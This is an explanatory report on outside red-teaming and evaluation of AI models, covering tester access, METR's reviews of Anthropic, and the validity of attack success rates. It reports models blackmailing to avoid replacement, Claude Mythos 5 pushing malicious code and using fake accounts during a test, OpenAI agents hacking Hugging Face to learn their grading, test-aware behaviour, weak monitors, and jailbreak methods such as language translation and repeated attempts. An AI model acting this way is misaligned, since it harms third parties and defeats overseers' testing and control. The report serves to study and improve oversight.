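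Several companies already gave selected researchers access, some with free credits. The authors welcomed these programs but considered them inadequate because the company chose who got in. Their strong impression was that applicants who knew OpenAI employees did better, while others never heard back. A company can also favor researchers who share its outlook, which excludes the people most likely to produce embarrassing findings, so the company never needs to suppress them.

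The safe harbors would loosen developers' control over tests of released models. They would not give testers access before release or deeper access to a system, and they would not require a company to fix what a tester reported. Because they are voluntary, a company could withdraw them.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programs that accept reports about more than security, and a shared center to pass each report to everyone it concerns. At present, a researcher whose jailbreak works on five companies' models may have to find five different contacts, and businesses that have built products on those models may hear nothing.

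### What outsiders could do by 2026

By 2026, several of the largest developers were giving selected outsiders much deeper access than the public had. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in advanced AI, did much of this work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study, assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

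Deep access can make a small test productive. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Outsiders without such access could not have attempted either test, because these systems are internal.

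How much access a tester needs depends on what they want to find out. Longpre and colleagues note that by 2023, researchers with ordinary access had shown that translating a request into a less common language could defeat GPT-4's safeguards. Testers in Arlington and Singapore later found the same weakness in other systems. Ordinary access is enough to discover some serious flaws, provided the developer doesn't close the tester's account.

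Academics without an invitation still had trouble getting access. For their 2026 experiment on red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to test closed models, which people can use only through the developer. They got no answer, even though four of the nine authors worked at Google, and ran the main experiment on five downloadable models instead.

A researcher who asks permission to test a model and gets no reply must either break the terms or study something else, a choice Longpre and colleagues had described two years earlier. The lack of a reply is not a refusal, and the team did find similar patterns when it used a frontier model as both attacker and target. But if many teams choose downloadable models, the public will learn least about the products most people use.

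Companies have reasons to be careful about whom they let test their models. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a university laboratory with fewer resources might be easier to break into.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

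The best documented example of access on a developer's terms is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was estimating how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, which is not red-teaming. But it faced the same questions about access and publication as an outside red team, and it published its answers.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work took eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

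METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. One published calculation based on benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Readers cannot examine most of the other evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, and METR reports that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This differs from the concern about misuse behind the 2024 terms of service. Anthropic may have worried that faster competitors could bring more dangerous AI sooner, or it may simply have wanted to protect trade secrets. Readers who cannot see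 the evidence cannot judge which motive applied to a particular item.

METR had secured the important right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether the findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they must take on trust. By contrast, nobody published the report from the 2024 exercise in Arlington, so most people did not know it existed.

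METR's access also corrected the public record. In August, Anthropic had published a report saying that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled its speed. METR read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speed-up of just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was more than twofold.

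In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, because 1.97 is less than 2, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders with only the public version could not have found this difference between the two documents.

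### How independent an invited evaluator can be

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

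Press reports emphasized different terms of the arrangement. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company could not veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could require redactions of some sensitive findings. These accounts are compatible. In the November assessment, METR published its conclusion, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for it.

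Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised this kind of access in September and compared it to the way government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees.

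Raji and colleagues reviewed studies of other industries that give some support to the concern about social ties. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. But an auditor who knows a company well can also understand its data faster.

Who pays the evaluator also matters. In a two-year randomized trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the inspected company did. METR avoids this direct conflict of interest. It took no fee from Anthropic for the November assessment, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months.

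In November, METR criticized Anthropic's public wording and disclosed how much the company had removed, which also counts against the idea that METR had become too friendly. But METR depends on companies for access. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and might not be invited back if it angers one of them. One critical report does not show that this dependence never affects its judgment.

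Even a completely independent evaluator would have trouble asking the public to accept conclusions without seeing the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature because companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control. An accountant can keep working papers private partly because other accountants would apply much the same standards to them, but two experts on AI risk might disagree about the same confidential evidence. METR reports that much of what Anthropic redacted was open to more than one plausible interpretation.

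### Changing who sets the terms

Ordinary audits involve a good deal of secrecy. Raji and colleagues compared thirteen audit schemes in fields such as finance, food and medicine, and classified only four as requiring public disclosure of an audit's contents. The inspected company chooses and pays the auditor in six of the ten third-party schemes. But an official or professional body must accredit those auditors, and every scheme gives auditors some way to see confidential information.

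These comparisons suggest that a model can be tested seriously even when its developer wants secrecy. Raji and colleagues proposed an oversight board like the one Congress created for company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. It could set standards for independence and scope, discipline auditors who broke them, and require auditors to change clients periodically. They also suggested that a regulator or accrediting body could choose the auditor, or that a central fund could pay for the audit. *Under the Radar?* called on governments to support outside evaluators and secure them regular access to models and data.

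Raji and colleagues cited NIST's test of facial recognition systems as an example of how to arrange access. Companies run their models through an interface NIST provides, so the agency can measure errors without the companies having to reveal how the models work. This method suits tests of outputs, such as searches for bias or jailbreaks. It would have been less useful to METR, which needed to know how Anthropic worked as well as what its models could do.

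They recommended keeping every audit report in a register and releasing at least a summary of each, either to the public or to people who had passed vetting. As a model for limiting disclosure, they mentioned a rule for accounting firms. If an inspection finds defects in a firm's work, the overseer keeps them private as long as the firm corrects them within 12 months. A similar rule for AI would give a developer time to close a dangerous loophole and a reason to do it quickly.

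Such a board could make mistakes, and a government might pressure it, just as officials reportedly held back the Arlington report. But it would separate the choice of evaluator from the choice of what evidence the public could see, two decisions Anthropic made together in 2026. The company could still have argued that publication would help its competitors, but the board would have decided whether that reason was good enough.

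## What experiments and measurement research show about the results

Even an evaluator that no developer chose or paid would have to tell its testers what to look for. If those instructions strongly affect what testers find, two red teams could report different results for equally safe models. The 2024 review of published exercises could not measure this effect because the exercises differed in too many other ways. In 2026, Feffer and colleagues published an experiment in which they varied only the instructions.

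### Thirteen differences between instructions

The researchers started with 228 published exercises and methods. People did the testing in 38 and software did it in the other 190. The researchers identified 13 ways the instructions varied, including how narrowly organizers described the harm, whether they defined it, whether they gave examples, how long testers had and what they could earn.

Two teams could test the same system for the same kind of harm with very different instructions, time limits and pay. Anthropic once asked testers to make a chatbot "behave badly," while Meta gave its testers definitions of hate speech, personal attacks and profanity. Organizers often gave human testers a list of forbidden actions but told AI testers to ignore legal and ethical limits. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. One study paid participants $38, and another paid security professionals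 $2,000 for ten hours' work.

### 45 versions of the same assignment

The researchers took five sets of real instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to cover three domains of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of specificity, which made 45 versions. The least specific version named only the domain, the middle one named a narrower type of harm within it, and the most specific added a particular example. For autonomy, the narrower type was misuse of intellectual property and the example was copying a long passage from a certain novel.

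The same language model then acted as the red team and wrote 100 attacks from each version. An automated procedure revised the attacks to be more effective. The researchers aimed them at five downloadable models, for a total of 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced a valid response. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each response from 1 to 10 for how fully it broke safety rules and did what the attacker wanted, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed by a standard like this one.

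| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Least specific about the harm | 18.3% |
| Middle level | 16.1% |
| Most specific | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions | 18.7% |

All four properties had statistically significant effects, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences this large. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may trigger refusals.

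### How much the instructions mattered

With more than 20,000 observations, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The gap between the least specific instructions and the middle level is 22 successes per 1,000 attacks, which would rarely change a decision about releasing a model. The gap for examples is more serious, because instructions with examples produced 1.5 times as many successes as those without.

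Some larger effects also partly cancel out in the averages. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general and 5.1% when they named a narrower type. Against an older model from the French company Mistral, attacks succeeded 33.2% of the time with the most specific instructions about psychological harm, up from 20.0% at the middle level of specificity. A regulator could not correct for this by requiring more specific instructions, since specificity lowered the success rate in one case and raised it in the other. A developer could also test several versions of the instructions and publish the lowest result, though the experiment is not evidence that any company has done this.

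The researchers then compared the effects of the instructions and the model. A typical change in the domain of harm multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.24, and a typical change of model multiplied them by about 1.31. If attacks succeed 17% of the time, the first change would raise the rate to about 20% and the second to about 21%. The researchers conclude that the focus of a test matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

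That conclusion holds only for the five downloadable models, which were about equally easy to attack. When the researchers added a much better-defended frontier model, the typical effect of changing the model rose from 1.31 to about 5.7, and the instructions mattered far less by comparison. A red team with imperfect instructions can therefore probably distinguish a well-defended model from a poorly defended one. It will have more trouble ranking two models with similar defenses, as a regulator comparing the leading developers might need to do.

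Changing the domain also changes more than the wording. A team that looks for psychological rather than physical harm is running a different test, so different results are unsurprising. This part of the experiment gives numerical support to the critics' point that whoever chooses the harms influences the verdict. The evidence about wording is weaker and comes mainly from the comparisons of length, examples and definitions.

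The researchers recorded which of those three properties each of five existing templates had, rather than assigning the properties experimentally. Two templates contained examples and three did not, so any other difference between the two groups could explain the gap. For instance, Gray Swan's template, which had no examples, came from a test of computer networks. A rewritten version about self-harm still included permission for testers to restart machines if necessary. If the template was a poor fit for testing chatbots, it would have made instructions without examples look less effective than they are.

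Replacing the attacker gave mixed support. When a frontier model wrote the instructions and attacks, success rates rose and the differences ran in the same directions. But in the main statistical test, the effects of examples and definitions lost significance, and regained it only when the researchers removed an adjustment for differences between the five templates. They removed it because it overlaps with the features it is supposed to separate. The same overlap means that five templates can reveal little about any one feature.

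No people took part in the attacks, although all five organizations had written their instructions for people. A person given a vague or badly adapted assignment can ask what it means or draw on experience. The attacking model apparently misunderstood some assignments, since the published samples include opening prompts that contain no harmful request. Part of the measured effect may therefore reflect how well one small model follows instructions. The scores also depend on a single automated judge, and the researchers acknowledge that another judge could have produced completely different rates.

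### When two success rates are comparable

Feffer and colleagues could compare rates from tests they had designed to match, but published comparisons often use tests that were not designed that way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on rates that are not comparable. All six researchers work for Microsoft, so their criticism comes from within the industry.

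Measurement researchers treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the chance that an attack will achieve its goal, much as a survey result is an estimate of what a whole population thinks. That chance depends on the threat model, which specifies the harms testers are looking for, who might cause them and by what means. Two success rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate and if each estimate is accurate.

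Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known study of jailbreaks broke the first condition by comparing success rates measured in different ways, much like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. For its own method, the team collected 392 replies to each harmful request, picked the most promising and counted the request as a success if that reply was harmful. For the rival, it collected only one reply per request. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison can't establish which method was better.

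Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition without any jailbreak. They sent 160 undisguised requests from an earlier study to a version of Meta's Llama 2 and collected 50 replies to each, using a setting that made the replies more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that repetition explains much of the apparent success of sophisticated attacks.

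### One model, 2% or 64%

Suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance of giving a harmful reply each time someone makes a forbidden request, and each try is independent. One company makes every request once and reports an attack success rate of 2%. Another makes every request up to 50 times and counts it as a success if any try works. The chance that all 50 tries fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the second company reports about 64%, roughly 32 times the first company's figure for the same model.

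The 2% describes the risk from someone who asks once and the 64% describes the risk from someone who keeps trying, so neither company has made a mistake. In January 2025, US government testers at NIST advised that testing over multiple attempts may give more realistic results. They were studying agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. When they repeated their attacks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to a summary by the software company Weights & Biases.

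A regulator might hope to convert one kind of score into the other with the same arithmetic, but the formula works only if every try has the same independent chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls* gives results from a test that Gray Swan ran on one of Anthropic's models, and they depart a long way from the formula:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if every try had an independent 4.7% chance |
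|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

A likely explanation is that the model was vulnerable on some tasks and very secure on others. For example, if it never failed on 37% of the tasks, no number of attempts could push the rate above 63%. A regulator who received only the 4.7% figure could not have calculated the 63% figure and would have had to ask for it.

The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Any report of a success rate for this model therefore has to state the setting, the number of attempts and the defenses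 in use.

Developers report these details differently. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic gave attack success rates for different numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score on known attacks, and Google and Meta gave no figures for repeated attempts. Anthropic's fuller disclosure makes its models look worse to a reader who notices only the largest number. Unless a regulator sets a common reporting rule, companies have a reason to report results in the more flattering way.

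### Harmless requests and uneven judges

The second condition, accuracy, can fail before the testing starts. Of the 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, ten were about political activities. The study that introduced the requests had used high success rates on those ten as evidence that OpenAI's models broke the company's own policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the policy and concluded that complying would be a clear violation in one case, borderline in seven, and clearly acceptable in two. Many of the questions asked only whether the model was able to do something forbidden, so a model could answer yes without ever doing it.

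Success rates for different harms are also hard to compare, because nobody has made the requests equally difficult. If attacks succeed 20% of the time for hate speech and 5% for weapons, the model may have stronger defenses against weapons requests, or the testers may have written easier requests for hate speech.

The judge can introduce an error too, even if it is equally accurate on every model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both produce harmful replies half the time and a judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. These counts for 100 replies from each model fit their figures:

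| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies that the judge catches | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless replies that it wrongly counts as harmful | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Replies that it judges correctly | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks much less safe, but only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes about it. This happens with real models. In one published study, a jailbreak worked on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. When ChatGPT judged the same attack, the figures were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order. A company could therefore improve its model's ranking by changing only the judge.

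Chouldechova and colleagues object when a company turns red-teaming findings into a percentage and uses it to claim that its model is safer than another. They do not object to red-teaming itself, and they point out that many red teams try to find examples of bad behavior without intending to measure how common it is. A tester who extracts a credit card number has proved that the model can leak it, regardless of the counting rules.

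### What a clean result tells a regulator

Regulators will often receive reports that testers found nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how reassuring such a report should be. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful replies, one can be 95% confident that the true rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%. A model that fails once in 100 prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, so a clean result is strong evidence against a flaw that common. Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, therefore rejects the view that such tests are close to worthless.

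The same result is very weak evidence that a model has no rare flaws. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520. To keep the chance of missing a flaw below 5%, testers need 299 prompts if the model fails once in 100, but almost 30,000 if it fails once in 10,000. A rare failure may be tolerable if the model produces an insult, but if it could give usable help with a weapon, a regulator would want far more evidence than a test of ordinary size can supply.

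Even these figures are optimistic, because the prompts in a real test are seldom independent. Test writers often produce many variations on a few ideas, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. By Kaur's method, 520 prompts in groups of 25 similar ones could provide only as much information as about 150 independent prompts. If an expert makes 100 attempts, each building on the last, they count statistically as one trial.

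For skilled testing, Kaur proposes trying the same procedure on a model that testers know has the flaw. If a red team finds the flaw in nine out of ten such attempts and rarely raises a false alarm, finding nothing in a new model is informative even after one or two campaigns. Kaur reports that developers often build suitable reference models but almost never publish how well their testers do against them. A new model might still behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which would make a clean result less reassuring than these rates suggest.

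The interim reporting requirement in the October 2023 executive order set no common counting rule, so officials could have received a score of 2% from one company and 64% from another for equally secure models, and wrongly concluded that one was less secure. To interpret the scores, they would have needed the instructions, the number of attempts, the definition of success, and the judge's error rate on each model. Companies mostly have these details already. Feffer and colleagues suggest describing the instructions along the 13 dimensions from their review where the exact text might help an attacker.

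Such a rule would make scores easier to interpret and low scores harder to manufacture, but it would not extend a test to harms that its designers left out. Feffer and colleagues reach this point from the influence of instructions on what testers attempt, and Kaur from the fact that a rate measured on one set of prompts sets no limit on the rate for others. A model could resist every attempt to obtain advice about weapons, under the strictest counting rule and the best judge available, and still reject qualified job applicants because they had taken time off to care for relatives.

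## How safety researchers' doubts differ

Safety researchers, who worry mainly about severe misuse of advanced AI or systems that act against human intentions, also distrusted tests of AI and published their own doubts in 2023 and 2024. Many of them designed such tests for a living. They usually write about "evaluations," a wider category that includes red-teaming, fixed sets of questions and trials of what a model can do.

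Safety researchers mainly fear that tests miss a model's dangerous abilities or intentions. If a test could reveal, without error, everything a model can do and would do given the chance, most of their doubts would disappear, but most of the accountability scholars' objections would remain. The developer would still decide whether to run the test and how to respond, and no one would be obliged to answer to the people the model had harmed.

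| Question | Accountability scholars | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms matter most? | Discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms people already suffer | Weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI |
| Why may a passed test mislead? | The developer chose what to test, and many harms arise only in use | Testers may not draw out everything the model can do, or it may behave differently when tested |
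| Who should test? | Independent auditors and people the system affects | Specialists with deep access to the model |
| What should follow? | Repairs, redress and a public say in how people use AI | Stronger safeguards or a halt to development |

The disagreement about harms is mostly about priorities. A safety researcher can accept that hiring tools discriminate today and still put weapons first, because a single successful attack could kill thousands of people. Accountability scholars can agree with that reasoning but object that rejected job applicants had no part in setting the priorities.

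Official and company documents have often followed the safety researchers' priorities. The four subjects in the 2023 executive order's interim reporting rule were all close to their concerns. The main risks in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic tests for bias elsewhere, but this report is about catastrophic risks and does not assess whether the company's models treat benefit claimants fairly.

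### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) made the safety researchers' case most fully in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. They wrote that when a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with the tools and methods they tried.

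Their best example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. In the original test, the model exploited 5% of the flaws. Another team gave it better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. A regulator who banned any model that scored above 50% would have approved GPT-4 Turbo on the original result and banned it on the later one, although nobody had changed the model.

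Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on a model's abilities. Kaur calculates that a clean result on hundreds of prompts can rule out a common flaw. The two findings are compatible because Kaur's applies to prompts of the kind the testers used, while Barnett and Thiergart are worried about methods nobody has tried yet.

Safety researchers are more hopeful about ruling out misuse. Testers need to find everything an attacker could get a model to do, which is less than everything it can do. They might manage this if they have advantages over attackers, such as permission to retrain the model or access to a version without safety training. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the model or the developer lets anyone download it. Testers can probably outdo an amateur, but a government's weapons program may have more money and expertise than they do.

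The answer therefore depends on who the attacker is. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society made a similar point to NIST, arguing that weapons risks are sociotechnical too. Safety researchers and accountability scholars disagree less about how to judge weapons risks than the table suggests.

Predicting what the next model will do is harder. Barnett and Thiergart describe a common plan in which a developer watches for a milder ability that should appear before a dangerous one. For example, a company might test regularly for simple hacking and strengthen its security when a model succeeds. The plan fails if a model acquires both abilities between two tests, or if a single improvement produces both at once. In their earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), they proposed that developers state the assumptions behind their tests, justify them, and halt development if they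 cannot.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems can deceive people, was more optimistic in *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) that better methods would solve the problem. It called current practice "much more an art than a science" and noted that ordinary shoes, by comparison, go through repeated bending tests before they are sold. It also cited research in which small changes to a prompt's format altered a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

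Apollo had a legal reason for wanting more rigorous tests. If a test result kept a product off the market, its developer might lose a great deal of money and challenge the decision in court, where a result that depended on the prompt's punctuation would be hard to defend. Accountability scholars argued that tests need legal backing, and Apollo argued that the tests would also have to improve to support legal decisions.

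Apollo did not want to wait for perfect methods before acting, but it suggested that comprehensive laws would have to come after the science matured. Its own comparison with aviation complicates this. Apollo dates the industry's mature period, when statistics backed safety standards, from about 1960. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, so legislators regulated aircraft for more than thirty years while engineers were still working out how to test them.

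Apollo also acknowledged that researchers in fairness and accountability had been evaluating AI for years. Its examples included model cards (standard summaries of a model's uses and limits) and Raji and colleagues' framework for auditing algorithms. The *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter by researchers, applauded Apollo's proposal but still added comments on history and "reinventing the wheel."

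### Why intentions are harder to test

By 2023, safety researchers were distinguishing between two kinds of evaluation. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can copy itself to another computer. An alignment evaluation examines what the model would try to do, such as whether it would resist being shut down.

To measure a capability, testers can train a model on the task, which makes it harder for the model to hide an ability it has. But if they train a model to copy itself, they cannot learn whether it would have done so without the training. To test alignment, they mostly have to watch how the model behaves, and a model that recognizes the test may behave well only because it is being tested. Some safety researchers hoped to avoid this problem by examining a model's internal workings, but they did not yet know how to do so reliably.

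Safety researchers' temporary answer in 2023 was that developers could rely on capability tests until models became stronger, because most models were too weak to cause a catastrophe even if they tried. Barnett and Thiergart warned in 2024 that researchers lacked "even theoretical approaches" for establishing that a model was truly aligned. Testers could give a model an apparent chance to do harm unobserved, but they would learn much less if it declined than if it took the chance, which would reveal a problem.

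Safety researchers also disagree about tests that do find bad behavior. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a dispute over a study in which models threatened with replacement used blackmail. A researcher named Lynch said the team had closed off the model's other options until a harmful one was the best way left to reach its goal. In his view, nobody had told the model to do harm, because it could still have accepted being replaced.

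The blackmail study showed that a model would resort to blackmail under pressure, but it could not show how often one would do so in an ordinary office. Singh and colleagues similarly noted that tests with hostile prompts cannot show how often a model would behave the same way with everyday users.

### The test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and ran the model without the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

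In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) concluded that the attempt caused no real-world harm but was still a serious incident.

AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies had similar problems, though these were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

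Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested. Better training might explain the improvement, or the models might have behaved well because they recognized a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

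Earlier research makes test recognition a plausible explanation. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that signs of it appeared 1–2% of the time in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in some experimental models. Models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when they induced it. These experiments are evidence that recognition can change behavior, but the percentages cannot show how fast it is spreading because they come from different models.

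A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave better or worse. Mythos 5 often attacked while reasoning that its targets were simulated, whereas the newer models behaved better when they mentioned testing. A tester who wanted to correct a score for this recognition would therefore not know whether to raise or lower it.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any alarming result on the grounds that the model treated the situation as fake. Good behavior deserves less weight when the model's output describes the situation as a test, since the model might behave differently in a situation it treats as real.

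A purely technical inquiry into the incident can also leave out questions of responsibility. The software maintainer had not agreed to take part in the test. Accountability scholars would want to know what AISI owed the maintainer, whether anyone outside the institute could enforce that obligation, and who would have paid for the damage if the malicious code had spread. AISI published an incident report and has since made its testing environment more secure. A better explanation of the model's behavior would help prevent another attack, but it would not settle who must compensate the victims if one occurred.

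### METR's doubts about a reassuring report

Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. The company had previously called it "very low," according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued in part that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from misalignment. One limitation it listed was that its models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

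In METR's October review of the argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

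Three years earlier, safety researchers had treated weak capabilities as a temporary reason to trust a model that nobody could prove was aligned. METR was still relying on much the same reason in October 2026, although models were far more capable by then. If capabilities keep growing, that reason will eventually no longer hold, and developers will need evidence about alignment that METR thought Anthropic did not yet have.

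METR's review was relatively light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. During Anthropic's publication review, the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but did not change their conclusions. This is evidence that Anthropic is willing to accept criticism. It also supports the accountability scholars' point about control, because the public learned of METR's doubts only with Anthropic's permission.

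In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then issued an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report. Outside reviewers can evidently get a developer to reconsider its argument, even if they can't make it change its plans.

### What security practitioners think went missing

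Security practitioners disagree about how AI companies have changed red-teaming. One of the people Singh and colleagues interviewed said that some resent hearing the term applied to fairness at all. Others object that what companies call red-teaming leaves out most of the original work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, which draws on experience in cybersecurity, argues that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has narrowed to a search for flaws in models. It proposes examining the whole process of designing, building and using a system as well as testing the model.

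A red team with that wider task might find problems that prompting a chatbot would not uncover, such as a contractor who still has a password after leaving or an engineer who has no one to report a problem to. This criticism overlaps with the accountability scholars' concern about institutions, but a security team usually works for the organization it examines and wants to protect it, while accountability scholars also want to protect people from it.

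In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how safety researchers largely saw an alignment crisis, because the agents had done something no one wanted, while security practitioners largely blamed the company for neglecting basic precautions.

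Both explanations fit the facts, but they call for different tests. An alignment researcher would study why the agents attacked another company. A security red team would have asked, before the evaluation began, whether the agents could reach the internet and who would notice if they did. The team could have asked the same questions about AISI's exercise without knowing anything about Mythos 5's intentions.

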